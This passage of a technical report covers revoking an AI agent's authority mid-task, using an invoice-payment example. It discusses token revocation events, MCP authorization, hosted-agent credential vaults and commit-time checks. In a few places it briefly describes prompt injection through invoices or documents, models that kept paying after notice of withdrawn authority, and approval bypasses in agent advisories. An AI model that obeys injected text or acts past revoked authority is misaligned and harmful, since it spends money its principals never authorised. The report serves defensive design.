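The identity provider could instead send `session-revoked`, which identifies the sign-in sessions to end and has no other fields of its own. This would stop the payments, along with anything else Dana is still allowed to do through that service. Ending the sessions does little harm to the invoice job, because a colleague has to take it over anyway. SailPoint's *Shared Signals Framework (SSF)* describes a product that monitors changes in employees' attributes and sends a session revocation when certain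 conditions hold.

CAEP is less useful if Dana stays in finance and her director withdraws approval for one supplier, because none of the eight event types describes the withdrawal of a single approval. If the approval were part of the token, the identity provider could report the withdrawal as a claims change. Otherwise, the payment service still has to check a record of approvals.

The framework also does not require the payment service to act on the events it receives. Depending on the deployment, an event may be merely information, a reason for further checks or an instruction to enforce. A company that buys a service advertised as supporting Shared Signals therefore has to find out what that service does when an event arrives.

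### Microsoft's continuous access evaluation

Microsoft runs a large system of this kind, which it based on CAEP. According to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation*, the company first tried shortening access tokens, but this made applications less reliable and annoyed users without eliminating the risk. Under continuous access evaluation (CAE), its identity provider, Entra, notifies services such as Exchange Online, SharePoint Online and Teams of five events:

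- An administrator deletes or disables the user's account.
- Someone changes or resets the user's password.
- An administrator turns on multifactor authentication for the user.
- An administrator revokes all the user's refresh tokens.
- Entra's risk detection rates the user as high-risk (SharePoint Online doesn't support this one).

Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID* (2026) points out that, without CAE, an administrator who disables an account and revokes its refresh tokens stops only renewals, so access tokens already issued keep working. CAE makes participating services refuse those tokens too.

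The service rejects the request with a 401 error, the usual code for a rejected credential, and a "claim challenge", which signals that the client's token is no longer valid even though it hasn't expired. The client should then ignore its cached token and send its refresh token and the challenge to Entra, which reassesses the user. After a revocation, Entra asks the user to sign in again.

The challenge gives an agent's harness clearer evidence of a revocation than an ordinary `invalid_token` error does, but the developer has to build in support for it. Without that support, the harness may keep sending the same token. Even with it, the harness will reach a sign-in prompt that nobody is there to answer, so it should pause the job and notify a person.

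Because events can cut off access, Microsoft lets tokens last up to 28 hours in these sessions instead of the usual hour or so. It aims to respond to the five events almost immediately but warns that delays can reach 15 minutes. Rules about network location take effect at once. If an administrator disables an account and immediately enables it again, SharePoint and Teams typically take 15 minutes to recognize the account as enabled, and Exchange typically takes 35 to 40.

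Dana's transfer is not one of the five events. Suppose the supplier accounts are in SharePoint, and she can read them because she belongs to a finance group. Microsoft warns that group membership changes may take up to a day to reach services like SharePoint. A 28-hour token issued at 09:00 on Monday would last until 13:00 on Tuesday, when the agent would be nearly finished. For urgent changes, Microsoft recommends revoking the user's sessions, so a company that uses CAE should include this step in its transfer procedure. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026) cautions that longer token lifetimes aren't necessarily good.

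Microsoft has added Continuous Access Evaluation (CAE) to its services one at a time. Azure DevOps, its platform for software teams, received CAE in a rollout that Wong (2025) expected to finish in mid-December 2025. CAE doesn't support guest accounts, so an outside accountant who ran an agent as a guest would not lose access as quickly as an employee. Microsoft's list of supported services also doesn't include a company's own payment service, so in Dana's case CAE could protect the documents and email but not the payments.

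### Agents that sign in as themselves

If the agent signs in under its own identity instead of using Dana's tokens, an event about her account doesn't affect its tokens. Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities* describes a version of CAE for programs, which covers only requests to Microsoft Graph, the interface through which programs reach Microsoft 365 data. This version supports identities for a company's own business applications and responds when an administrator disables or deletes one, or when Entra rates it as high-risk. It doesn't support managed identities, which Azure creates and maintains for programs that run there. Its tokens last 24 hours, according to Microsoft's *Conditional Access (CA)*, a set of project notes.

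It is unclear whether this protection extends to Microsoft's new agent identities. It may, because Microsoft built them on the same type of directory object as its other program identities, as the security company Semperis explains. But that doesn't prove that the same events work for them, and Microsoft's project notes list access policies for agent identities as a public preview. A company can test this by disabling a trial agent identity that holds an unexpired token, then timing how long Graph continues to accept the token.

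Even if the test succeeds, none of the three events concerns Dana. Disabling an identity that several employees' jobs share would stop all of those jobs.

### Asking a decision service before each payment

The payment service could also request permission before each payment. AuthZEN, a standard from another OpenID Foundation working group, defines how a service sends such a request to a separate decision service. Here the question would be whether this agent, acting for Dana, may pay this invoice. The decision service applies the company's rules to its records about Dana and returns an answer.

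Tulshibagwale and Gazitt (2025), in *How AuthZEN, and Shared Signals & CAEP complement each other*, explain why companies need both standards. A single web page may draw on hundreds of resources, each needing its own decision, so the decision service has to answer very quickly. Fetching facts from several other services for each decision would be slow, and an outage at any of those services could delay the answer. The decision service therefore answers from a local copy of the facts, which CAEP events update in the background. The same framework can also deliver changes of group membership, which would cover Dana's finance group.

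Checking before every action adds no protection if every check uses the same old record. If the event about Dana never arrives, the decision service approves every payment until the job ends, and the log records a successful check for each one.

The argument about speed is also weaker for an agent that pays one invoice every two minutes than for a web page. The decision service could query the staff directory afresh for each payment and use its local copy for frequent, harmless requests. Payments would then stop whenever the directory was down, but most invoices can wait an hour. (Dana's role can still change between the answer and the payment, which only a check inside the write itself can rule out.)

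In *Contextual Agent Authorization Mesh (CAAM)*, a proposal that lapsed in August 2026, Barney, Pioli and Watson (2026) likewise object that CAEP signals concern whole sessions and arrive asynchronously, so they can't be used to approve individual tool calls. In their design, a small program beside the agent intercepts every call and receives Shared Signals events. When an event changes the session's risk or participants, the system must immediately narrow what the agent can do.

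### Whether anyone has to tell the model

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, a draft by Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), gives the most direct guidance on revocation signals for agents. An IETF working group adopted it, and by September 2026 a successor draft had replaced it, so its rules could still change. The July version of the IETF draft allows any participant, including the agent and its tools, to subscribe to Shared Signals events. Recipients should respond by reducing access, for example by ending local sessions, discarding cached tokens, obtaining new tokens with tighter limits or re-evaluating their policies.

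The draft also requires recipients to enforce a revocation without undue delay and forbids them to keep using cached tokens or decisions that are no longer valid. If Dana's harness subscribed, it would have to discard its 11:00 payment token when the event arrived. This would prevent the harness from using the token even if the payment service hadn't subscribed and would still have accepted it until noon.

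Neither requirement involves the model's context. The draft includes the language model among the participants that may subscribe, but a model can receive an event only if the harness adds it to the context, and the draft's listed responses don't include correcting the context. The Shared Signals Framework and CAEP don't require this correction either. CAAM comes closer, because narrowing the agent's capabilities could remove the payment tool, but the line that calls Dana a finance manager would remain in the context.

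This omission matters most where a service accepts whatever the agent submits, because a notice may be the only thing that stops an unauthorized payment. In Santos-Grueiro's experiment, the notice nearly always stopped the payment for three of the five models. Where services refuse unauthorized requests, a notice can still spare the agent failed calls and help it prepare a proper handover.

A CAEP event contains most of what such a notice needs, including the person, the new role and, if the sender supplies it, the time of the change. It may also include an explanation written for the user, such as CAEP's example "You're no longer connected to a trusted network." The harness should write its notice from the structured fields and leave out the explanation, because another service's free text doesn't belong in a system message. The notice should also list the permissions Dana has lost.

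### Events that never arrive

An event stream can fail without anything looking wrong. Dana's payment service might receive no events for a week because nobody changed roles or because the stream had broken. Tulshibagwale, Cappalli and colleagues therefore let a receiver request a verification event, a test message to confirm that delivery works. But the transmitter may send it out of order, so the test message could arrive at 11:30 while the event about Dana was still waiting in a queue.

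Either side can also pause or disable a stream. The transmitter should keep events for later while a stream is paused, though it may drop some, and it keeps none while the stream is disabled. A transmitter may also shut down a stream because the receiver seems inactive. With push delivery, receiving events doesn't count as activity, so the receiver has to call the transmitter's management interface from time to time. The transmitter must announce that it is pausing or disabling a stream, but a receiver that misses the announcement will also miss the events that follow.

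The payment service could request a test message every few minutes and switch to direct lookups if none arrives. It should also fetch Dana's current role after any interruption, because resuming a stream may not recover events the transmitter dropped. Short-lived tokens are a second safeguard against a lost event, if the authorization server rereads her role when renewing them.

### Services and subjects that don't match

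Two products can both claim to support CAEP and still be unable to exchange the event that Dana's transfer requires. *CAEP Interoperability Profile 1.0* (Tulshibagwale, Deshpande and Schreiber, 2026), a draft, sets out the minimum that products should have in common. It covers revoked sessions, changed credentials and changes in a device's compliance with company policy, but a product needs to support only one of these. It doesn't cover changes to claims in a token. According to the OpenID Foundation, the working group decided in September 2026 to revise the profile and restart the review.

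A transmitter is also allowed to accept a receiver's request for events about a person and then send none, partly to avoid revealing who has an account. The payment service may therefore receive no events about Dana even if its request to follow her account succeeds.

When an event arrives, the payment service still has to connect it to the agent. The framework has standard fields for a user, device, session, application, tenant (a customer organisation), organisational unit or group, but none specifically for an agent. The interoperability profile requires products to recognise people by email address or by an identifier from a named issuer. If the event identifies Dana by email and the agent's token contains only the agent's name, the service can't match the two without a record of which agent sessions are running for which users.

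The opposite error is to identify the target too narrowly. If an administrator revokes the sign-in session in Dana's browser, the agent's separate session may continue. Under CAEP, an event with several identifiers applies to every session that matches all of them. For a transfer, the event should therefore identify Dana and her company but no particular session or device.

*Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026), an exploratory draft for platforms that host many agents, notes that there is not yet a signal for telling an authorization server that an agent's identifier has been permanently retired. The platform just stops signing the statements that the agent exchanges for access tokens. In the draft's example, each statement lasts five minutes. If access tokens last an hour, a retired agent could exchange its last statement just before it expires and keep access for up to 65 minutes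 after the platform stopped signing.

### Proposals for agent identity without fast revocation

Newer proposals for identifying agents mostly leave this problem to other systems. Jablonski, Müller and colleagues compared five of these proposals in *The De-Provisioning Gap in Identity Management for Agentic AI*, presented at a Brazilian security conference in 2026. They used five criteria, condensed from 43 challenges in the OpenID Foundation's report on agents. They define rapid de-provisioning as revoking permissions reliably, immediately and permanently, with the change reaching every system involved.

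| Criterion | OIDC-A | A2A | LDP | A-JWT | SPIFFE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governance at scale | Yes | Partially | Yes | Partially | Partially |
| Proof of whom the agent acts for | Yes | Partially | Yes | Yes | No |
| Narrower permissions when delegating | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Portable agent identity | Partially | Partially | Partially | Partially | Yes |
| Rapid, verifiable de-provisioning | No | No | No | No | No |

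OIDC-A adds information about agents to a widely used sign-in standard, and A-JWT does something similar for access tokens. A2A and LDP are protocols for agents that work together, though A2A deliberately leaves most security functions to other standards. SPIFFE, which identifies programs through short-lived credentials, scored "No" in the last row because it relies on expiry instead of immediate revocation.

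Jablonski and colleagues compared only five proposals, which they chose from those their group had already studied, without a systematic search. Only a few people scored each one. They also didn't score Shared Signals or CAEP, the standards for sending revocation notices between services. Their result therefore shows that none of the five proposals solves the problem by itself, but it doesn't show whether a company could solve it by combining one of them with CAEP.

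IDPro's *Assembly Required*, an article about the IETF draft by one of the people behind that draft, argues for combining existing standards. It contends that the standards agents need already work at enormous scale and that the industry has an "assembly gap". The argument is persuasive on speed, since Microsoft already cuts off users within minutes. It is less persuasive on verification, because the framework lets a receiver confirm that an event arrived but doesn't require it to report that it stopped the agent.

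CAEP offers a partial check, in that a service can send a `session-presented` event to report that it has seen a sign-in session in use. If the payment service sent these events to the identity provider, one might arrive at 11:40 for a session that the provider had revoked at 11:22, and an administrator could investigate while Dana's agent was still paying invoices.

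## Hosted agents whose credentials change while they run

If Dana's company rents a platform to run its agents, the platform stores the agent's credentials and attaches them to each call. Someone can replace or remove her payment token while the model's context still lists her as a finance manager. The platform and the protocol that connects the agent to its tools determine which calls stop and when.

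### The Model Context Protocol without sessions

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). An MCP server offers tools, such as those for searching supplier accounts or making payments. A client inside the harness fetches the list of tools, passes it to the model and sends the server the calls the model chooses. Before July 2026, a client began with a handshake, and the server could then give it a session identifier to send with later requests. Operators often needed a shared store of sessions, or a load balancer that returned each client to the same machine, according to the release candidate notes from Model Context Protocol (2026).

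The revision of 28 July 2026 removed the handshake and the session identifier. Each request now includes the protocol version and client details, so any copy of the server can answer it (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A server that needs to keep data between calls, such as a half-prepared batch of payments, can issue a handle, which the model passes back as an argument.

This removes one place where a server might have kept Dana's role from 09:00, but a handle can cause the same problem. If the agent opens a payment batch at 10:40, the batch's handle goes into the context, where a summary may preserve it until Tuesday. A server that accepts the handle as proof of permission would let the agent keep adding payments. The server should use the handle only to find the batch, and check separately who is making the call.

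The revision also changed how tools wait for a person's confirmation. The server returns a request for confirmation, and the client later resends the original call with the answer attached. The second call also needs a valid token, so the server can refuse it if Dana has lost her permission in the meantime. LangChain's approval feature does not make a second check.

### What servers must check and what they may skip

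Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* requires a client to send an access token with every HTTP request. The June 2025 revision (Model Context Protocol, 2025) already required this for requests within one session. The server must check that the token is valid and that the authorization server issued it for that MCP server. It answers an invalid or expired token with a 401 error, and should answer a token that lacks a necessary permission with a 403.

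All this applies only to servers that use authorization, which is optional. A server running locally beside the agent should take its credentials from its environment, so a fixed key from 09:00 on Monday may still work on Tuesday. The specification also doesn't cover how the authorization server works. A payment server that checks tokens locally would still accept Dana's token until noon.

An MCP server is not allowed to forward the client's token to another service. This prevents a service from accepting a token meant for a different one, but the payment server still needs its own credential for the company's accounting system. If that credential belongs to a shared account, the payment server's check is the last one that could stop the payment.

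The rules for 403 errors work better for a client that needs more access than for one whose user has lost some. A client acting for a user should normally request a new token with all the permissions it requested before, plus any that the server named in the error. The Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts the protocol, presents this as a clarification for long-running work. But after 11:22, the client would be requesting a payment permission that Dana has lost. An authorization server that checks her current role will refuse, but one that only asks for her consent may grant the request because she clicks "approve" out of habit. The specification also lets clients handle the error in other ways, and for payments the harness should stop and alert someone in finance.

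Each HTTP request must now name its method and tool in the headers, so a gateway in front of the company's servers can block a tool without parsing the rest of the request. If the gateway can also identify Dana from the token, the company can block her agent's payment calls in one place, even if separate teams run the servers.

### Tool lists and documents in caches

A server must now attach two caching hints to each tool list: how long a client may reuse it, and whether different users may share it. According to Model Context Protocol's *Caching hints*, the official Python toolkit defaults to a lifetime of zero and no sharing. An example for the PHP toolkit in Model Context Protocol's *Caching* sets the lifetime to an hour.

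With a one-hour lifetime, a tool list that Dana's harness fetched at 11:20 stays in use until 12:20. The harness may therefore still offer the model the payment tool 58 minutes after her transfer. A server can notify clients when its list changes, but the new revision of the Model Context Protocol requires clients to opt in to those notices.

An outdated list does little harm if the server checks each call, because the server rejects the call if the model tries to use the payment tool. But a server that controls access only by leaving tools off the list is unsafe, since a client can still call a tool from an earlier list. Some clients also keep lists much longer than an hour. Anthropic's API has a beta feature that includes a record of the server's tool list in the response, and later requests in that conversation use the record instead of fetching the list again.

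The same hints apply when a client reads a document from an MCP server, but caching documents is riskier. If the harness fetched a supplier's file at 11:15 with a one-hour lifetime, it can give the model the cached copy at 12:10. No request reaches the server, so the rule about sending a token with every request offers no protection. The lifetime should be zero for any record that a user might lose permission to read.

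### Credentials in a vault

Claude Managed Agents is Anthropic's hosted service for running agents. A developer defines an agent once, with its model, instructions and tools, and starts a session for each job. Anthropic runs the harness, while the code the model writes runs in an isolated container called a sandbox. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (2026) explains that credentials are kept out of the sandbox because malicious instructions in a document could otherwise lead the model to read its own environment and leak a token.

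The platform keeps tokens in a vault, a collection of credentials for one end user. Each MCP credential works with one server address, and the developer specifies which vaults a session may use. When the model calls a tool, a proxy fetches the matching token and adds it to the request. *How Secure Are Claude Managed Agents?*, an independent review by hi120ki, found that the model never sees the token and code in the sandbox can't reach it. Developers can't read stored secrets back either. For command-line tools, the sandbox holds only a placeholder. According to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents*, the platform attaches the real key at the network boundary, and only for domains the developer has allowed.

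(The platform and the protocol haven't moved in step. In August 2026, Zuplo's *Claude Managed Agents* page still listed the service as using the older version of MCP with the handshake. This makes no difference to the token rule, which both versions include.)

Replacing, archiving or deleting a credential affects running sessions without a restart. A replacement key for a command-line tool takes effect on the next call. For MCP credentials, Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* says only that the platform looks them up again "periodically", without giving an interval or maximum delay. A company that needs a firm limit should also revoke the token at the authorization server, because removing a token from a vault doesn't invalidate it.

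Archiving one credential erases its secret but leaves a record for auditors, whereas deleting it leaves no record. Archiving a whole vault erases all its secrets. New sessions that refer to the vault then fail, but running sessions continue. This matters because anyone with a key to the same workspace can start a session with Dana's vault, so stopping her invoice job doesn't prevent another job from paying invoices with her token.

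### Dana's job on a hosted platform

Suppose Dana's vault has credentials for the payment server, the document store and email. At 11:23, a script in the personnel system archives the payment and document store credentials but leaves the email credential, since she can still use email. If the payment server still accepts the token, the agent can keep paying invoices until the platform looks up the credentials again.

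After that, the platform finds no payment credential and tries to connect without one. The payment server rejects the connection because it requires authentication. A server without authentication, like some of the enterprise MCP servers described earlier, would accept it, so archiving the credential would not stop the platform from connecting.

A second vault could also let the agent keep its access after the removal. When several vaults have a credential for the same server, the platform uses the first match. If the session lists Dana's vault and then a shared finance vault, the agent may switch to the shared credential once hers is archived, and continue making payments under an account that her transfer didn't affect. A script that removes someone's access therefore has to check every vault the session lists.

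The developer may get more information about a failure than the model does. According to Anthropic's *MCP connector*, the session reports an authentication error that names the server, then continues. The developer's code can stop the work, replace the credential or let the agent continue without that server's tools. If the code ignores the error, the agent may spend the night preparing payments it can't make.

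| Change to the credential | Effect on the agent's calls | Notice to the developer | Dana's role in the context |
|---|---|---|---|
| New token with the same rights | They continue | No vault event | Finance manager |
| New token with fewer rights | Some fail or return less | No vault event, perhaps an error | Finance manager |
| Archived or deleted | They fail if the server requires authentication | A vault event and a session error | Finance manager |
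| Renewal refused | They fail once the old token stops working | A vault event and a session error | Finance manager |

The last column never changes because the agent's system prompt is fixed for the life of the session, according to Anthropic's *Session operations*. The developer can change which tools and MCP servers the agent has, but only while the session is idle. On supported models, the developer can also append a system message, a refresh method described earlier. Anthropic's *Session event stream* specifies that this message doesn't replace the original prompt.

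If several agents share the session, the message reaches only the main one, while vault credentials apply to all of them. The second agent, which follows up on purchase orders, could lose access to the document store without any explanation. Dana's transfer might also take effect while the session is waiting for someone to approve a large payment. The platform rejects a system message sent on its own until the developer has dealt with the pending call, so the code should deny the payment first and then send the message.

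The developer could continue the job by putting a colleague's payment token in Dana's vault. The payments would then be authorized, but the model would still be working for Dana, and it might send her a report about supplier accounts that only the colleague may see. Starting a new session with the colleague's own vault avoids this.

### Getting word to the developer

A company can subscribe to webhooks, which are messages the platform sends to a web address the company chooses. Anthropic's *Subscribe to webhooks* lists events for archiving or deleting a vault or credential and for a failed renewal, but none for replacing a secret. If the script replaces the token Dana's agent uses with one that has fewer rights, the company receives no webhook about the change.

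Each message contains an event type and an identifier but not the full record. The company's code must fetch the vault, work out that it belongs to Dana, and find the sessions that use it. The developer can store the company's own user ID in the vault to identify its owner, but needs a separate list of running sessions to find the ones that use it. Messages may arrive out of order, and Anthropic disables an address after about 20 failed deliveries in a row. For a planned change, the script that alters the credential should notify the session directly instead of relying on a webhook.

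When a renewal fails, the developer can run a diagnostic that returns "valid", "unknown" or "invalid". "Valid" means that the token works, but it doesn't confirm that Dana's role is current. "Unknown" means a temporary fault. "Invalid" means that the grant is gone or the authorization server refused the renewal, and Anthropic advises asking the user to authorize access again. After a transfer, following that advice would invite Dana to restore access she should no longer have.

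### Renewal during a session in Claude Cowork

Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, can replace a different kind of credential. When a company chooses its own model provider for Cowork, it can install a credential helper, a small program on the employee's computer that supplies a token for that provider. The token authorizes calls to the model but gives no access to invoices or other business data.

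Cowork passes the helper a mode that indicates why it is running. In interactive mode, the employee has just started a session, so the helper may open a sign-in page. In `mid-session-refresh` mode, the provider has rejected a running session's credential, and the helper should renew it silently or report failure. According to Anthropic, Cowork allows the helper at most 20 seconds in this mode so that a slow helper can't hold up the work. A separate mode covers scheduled tasks, where no employee is present.

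Since the company writes the helper, it could have the helper check the staff directory before supplying a token. If Dana had left the company, the helper could withhold the token, and her agent would stop when the provider rejected the old one, because it could no longer call the model. This works poorly for a transfer, because withholding the token would also stop work she is still allowed to do, and the provider has no reason to reject her existing token when she changes roles.

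When the cache lifetime (an hour by default) runs out, Cowork runs the helper at the start of the next session, so a long session may continue unchecked for as long as the provider accepts its token. A company can also turn off renewal during sessions. Cowork then keeps the old credential until the next session and shows the employee a prompt when the credential expires, which is of little use when an agent is running overnight.

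### Hiding the secret without hiding the change

There is a strong case for keeping credentials away from the model. If a model has never read a token, it can't copy that token into an email, a summary or its saved memory. The company can also replace a stolen token, or remove Dana's, without the model's cooperation. This matters because some models in Santos-Grueiro's tests carried on after a notice.

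The protection covers the token itself but doesn't limit what the agent can do with it. Hidden instructions in a supplier's invoice could still lead the agent to request a payment, and the proxy would attach the credential as usual. Limits on tools and amounts, along with the payment server's own checks, have to guard against such payments.

The drawback is that the model plans with permissions it no longer has. On a short task, a clear refusal may be enough to correct it, as in Santos-Grueiro's coding tasks. In Dana's case, the agent might match several hundred invoices before it attempts its next payment and discovers that someone else must pay them.

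A credential with fewer rights can mislead the model even when every call succeeds. Suppose the document store now shows the agent only the files that Dana may see in her new job. A search for a purchase order then returns nothing. An expired token might produce the same result, but renewing the credential will not help here because the empty result is correct for Dana's new role. The model may flag a legitimate invoice as suspicious because it cannot find the purchase order.

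The script can tell the model that Dana lost her payment and supplier-account permissions at 11:22 without showing it any tokens or other secrets. It should remove the credentials first, so that a delay in delivering the message doesn't leave the agent able to make payments. It can then interrupt the session, which may take a while if a tool call is in progress. Once the session is idle, it can remove the payment server from the agent's tools. When the agent resumes, the notice should tell it to list the paid and unpaid invoices for whoever takes over, using only information that person is allowed to see.

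## Checking authority at the moment of the write

Short-lived tokens, revocation events and vault changes all shorten the time in which Dana's agent can pay invoices without authority, but none eliminates it. The payment service can eliminate it for its own writes by checking her authority and making the payment in one indivisible step. Santos-Grueiro, who tested how models behave when someone withdraws an approval, also designed such a check, called commit-time authorization, and implemented it in a program called CommitGate.

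### What the service has to check

The check applies to one exact write, such as paying 3,200 to a particular supplier for a particular invoice. The evidence for it has up to five parts:

| Part | What must be true | Example for one of Dana's invoices |
|---|---|---|
| Live grant | Someone entitled to permit this exact write has done so and hasn't withdrawn it | The director's approval of the payment |
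| Current facts | The facts on which the permission depends still hold | The invoice hasn't changed since the approval, and Dana is still a finance manager |
| Finished dependencies | Earlier steps are complete | The purchase-order match has finished |
| Exact match | The request is the same as the write that the grant covers | Same invoice, supplier account and amount |
| Permitted path | The run making the request may still proceed | Nobody has cancelled this session |

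The company sets a policy that lists which parts each type of write needs and which system may confirm each part. A grant and an exact match are required, and the other parts are optional.

These facts are usually stored in different systems. An approval service records the director's decision, the accounting system tracks changes to the invoice, and the staff directory lists Dana's role. Each system signs its own claims, and trusted software collects them. The agent can only pass along identifiers that point to the evidence, so nothing in the model's context counts as proof, including an old line about someone's role or a sentence in a supplier's email.

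A complete set of claims forms one justification. A payment may have several, for example if two directors have each approved it. One valid justification is enough, so if one director withdraws approval, the payment can still go ahead under the other's. But the service must not combine parts of two justifications to make a new one.

### Two approvals for one ticket

Santos-Grueiro illustrates the danger with a support ticket. Someone gives approval 3 for a change to the ticket at version 7. After the ticket moves to version 8, someone gives approval 4 for the change and later revokes it. Nobody revokes approval 3.

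Suppose the service checks each requirement separately and accepts any valid claim that meets it. It accepts approval 3 as the live approval. As evidence that the ticket is at the right version, it accepts a claim naming version 8 that came with approval 4. Both claims are genuine and current, so the change goes through, even though no live approval covers it. Approval 3 was for an earlier version, and approval 4 no longer exists.

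The same could happen to an invoice that a supplier amends from 900 to 9,000. The director's approval of the original is still on file, but the approval of the amended version is no longer in force. An agent following a checklist could combine the two approvals and pay 9,000.

Commit-time authorization prevents this by requiring every claim to specify the justification it belongs to. Approval 3's justification fails because it is for the wrong version, approval 4's fails because its grant is gone, and a mixture of the two fails because its claims belong to different justifications. If approval 4 were still live, its complete justification would pass and the change would go ahead.

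So far this mistake has appeared only in cases built to test for it. In one, CommitGate rejected a mixed justification from LangChain's agent framework, but applied the write after Santos-Grueiro removed the seven lines of code that compare the names.

### How CommitGate decides

CommitGate receives the exact write and an ordered list of possible justifications, then works as follows:

1. It takes the next justification on the list. If a required part is missing, it makes a note of that and moves on.
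2. It verifies the signatures and looks up the current state of each fact with the system that owns it.
3. It tests all the parts of that justification together. If any part fails, it returns to step 1.
4. When a justification passes, it sends the write to the service, which checks again while making the change.
5. If none passes, it refuses the write and reports either that evidence was missing or that the evidence was complete but no longer valid.

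Only the check in step 4 makes the write safe, because the facts can change after step 3. In the simplest case, the service owns all the relevant records and locks them while it repeats the selection and makes the change. A withdrawal that arrives while the lock is held has to wait, so no withdrawal can take effect between the check and the write.

The service needs to repeat the whole selection. Suppose CommitGate forwards a payment under one director's approval, and the director withdraws that approval a moment later. If the service rechecked only that approval, it would refuse the payment even if another director's approval was still valid. By going through the list again, it finds the other approval and pays.

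A service can also do all of this itself. In Santos-Grueiro's tests, services with the full set of checks built in were just as safe without CommitGate. As a separate program, CommitGate lets several services share the selection logic and gives a clearer reason when evidence is missing.

### Approval withdrawn after the check

A correct check can still permit an unauthorized payment if Dana's role changes just after the check. To test this, Santos-Grueiro ran eight cases on each of three services, half of them authorized. One defence, which rechecked the state of the record shortly before the write, let through 9 of the 12 unauthorized writes, including all three where the change came after the check. The services that checked within the write refused all 12 unauthorized writes and carried out all 12 authorized ones.

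A larger test gave the same result. Shu (2026), in *Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents*, generated 10,302 proposed actions and changed the circumstances of many of them between approval and execution. A check at approval time alone let through all 4,403 that had become invalid. Checking only that the action was unchanged let through 60.5%, and checking only the permissions let through 39.0%. Checking both at the moment of execution let through none, and it blocked none of the 5,899 valid actions. (Here too, the changes were of kinds that the mechanism was designed to detect.)

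Agent-side measures achieve much less. *Mind the Gap* combined prompt rewriting, change monitoring and the merging of separate tool calls into one, but the share of runs with a check-then-use flaw fell only from 12% to 8%.

Authority can also run out without anyone revoking it. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (Peng, 2026) uses as its main example a team that has spent 9 credits of a daily limit of 10 when two agents each ask to transfer 1 credit from different accounts. Each request is within the limit when the service checks it, but if both go through, the team will have spent 11. Because the transfers touch different accounts, a test for conflicting changes to an account would miss the problem. The service has to check the budget and deduct from it in the same step as the transfer, or reserve the credit in advance. A single lock on everything would also work, but unrelated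 payments would have to wait for each other, and a payment awaiting a person's approval could hold up the rest.

### Approvals and payments in separate services

The payment service can lock its own records but not the approval service's. If it looks up the director's approval and then pays, the director may still withdraw the approval in between.

CommitGate uses a reservation, which is a permit for one exact write. The approval service issues it after confirming that the approval is live. The reservation specifies the approval, the write, the version of the record and an expiry time, and it includes a single-use number. The payment service checks the reservation and uses it up in the same step as the payment.

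Santos-Grueiro compared this with three simpler defences in a workflow where one service held approvals and another held tickets. Five models each prepared the write three times for every combination of case and defence. The model made no difference to the outcome:

| What happened to the approval | Check the ticket's version only | Look up both services, then write | CommitGate with a reservation |
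|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Written | Written | Written |
| Withdrawn before the final lookup | Written without authority | Refused | Refused |
| Withdrawn after the final lookup | Written without authority | Written without authority | Refused |
| Replaced by a current approval | Written | Written | Written |

(The middle column covers two defences, which gave identical results.)

The drawback of a reservation is that it can outlast the approval it depends on. In one test, the approval service issued a reservation at tick 10 of a simulated clock, set to expire at tick 12. The owner revoked the approval at tick 11. The ticket service would still accept the reservation at tick 12, but refused it at tick 13.

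With real clocks, the limit is the reservation's lifetime plus twice the largest clock error. Say the lifetime is ten seconds and each clock may be off by a millisecond. In the worst case, the approval service's clock is a millisecond fast, so it stamps the reservation with an expiry a millisecond too late. The payment service's clock is a millisecond slow, so it reaches that time another millisecond late. A payment can then go through up to 10.002 seconds after the reservation was issued, even if the director revoked the approval right after the reservation was issued.

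That is much better than an access token, which might work for another 38 minutes and for any number of payments. Immediate revocation would still require the payment service to check back with the approval service, or the two to coordinate each write. There is also less evidence about withdrawal during a reservation's life, which Santos-Grueiro tested only on the simulated clock. In all the runs behind the table, the owner withdrew the approval before the approval service issued a reservation.

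Other designs set a different cutoff for revocation. In *AID-Guard* (2026), a revocation invalidates a request only if it comes before the system records the request as submitted. *CONTINUITY* (2026) checks for revocation again at the final write, even if a permit hasn't expired, so it would catch a director's change of mind that a CommitGate reservation would miss. But when Santos-Grueiro ran CONTINUITY's code, it accepted a permit for version 7 of a ticket that was already on version 8, which CommitGate refuses.

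### How old a permission may be

In *The UCONABC Usage Control Model* (2004), Park and Sandhu observed that access control usually checks permission when access is requested and then lets access continue without further checks. This suits neither long-lived access nor immediate revocation. They proposed usage control, which allows decisions during use as well as before it. Use can also change the facts those decisions depend on, as when buying an e-book reduces the buyer's balance. Peng's shared budget is a problem of this kind.

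Usage control describes what a system should decide, but the system may still receive the facts late. *Stale-Safe Security Properties for Group-Based Secure Information Sharing* (Krishnan, Niu and colleagues, 2008) assumes that a distributed system will always act on slightly old information, and defines how it can do so safely. Weak stale-safety allows an action if the latest refresh of the facts showed that it was authorized, even if that refresh came before the request. Strong stale-safety requires a confirmation after the request and before the action. Either can have a time limit.

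Suppose the authorization server read Dana's role when it issued the 11:00 token. A payment at 11:23 could meet the weak standard, because the last refresh showed that she was a finance manager. It would fail the strong standard, which requires the payment service to confirm her role after the request arrives. Krishnan and colleagues consider the weak standard acceptable in many cases for reading but often risky for writing, since other people may act on a wrong change before anyone can undo it. For example, a supplier paid by mistake may already have shipped the goods.

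Even the strong standard leaves a gap between the confirmation and the action. A commit-time check removes this gap if one service owns all the facts. Otherwise, a reservation still leaves a short delay. Santos-Grueiro compares this to weak stale-safety, with the delay limited by the reservation's expiry time.

### Approvals that covered the wrong thing

Santos-Grueiro collected 17 published security advisories to find out whether such failures occur in real products. They cover the coding tools Cursor and Claude Code and the agent OpenClaw, and the flaws they describe have all since been fixed. In each case, a user or operator had approved something and the product did something else.

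In five of these cases, the approval stayed valid after a change that should have invalidated it. One OpenClaw flaw, described in GitLab's *GHSA-8g75-q649-6pv6* (2026), let someone get approval to run a script and then rewrite the script before it ran, so the same command had a different effect. In the other four, someone edited a tool server's command, changed where the system looks for programs, redirected a folder link, or tightened the policy while an action was waiting.

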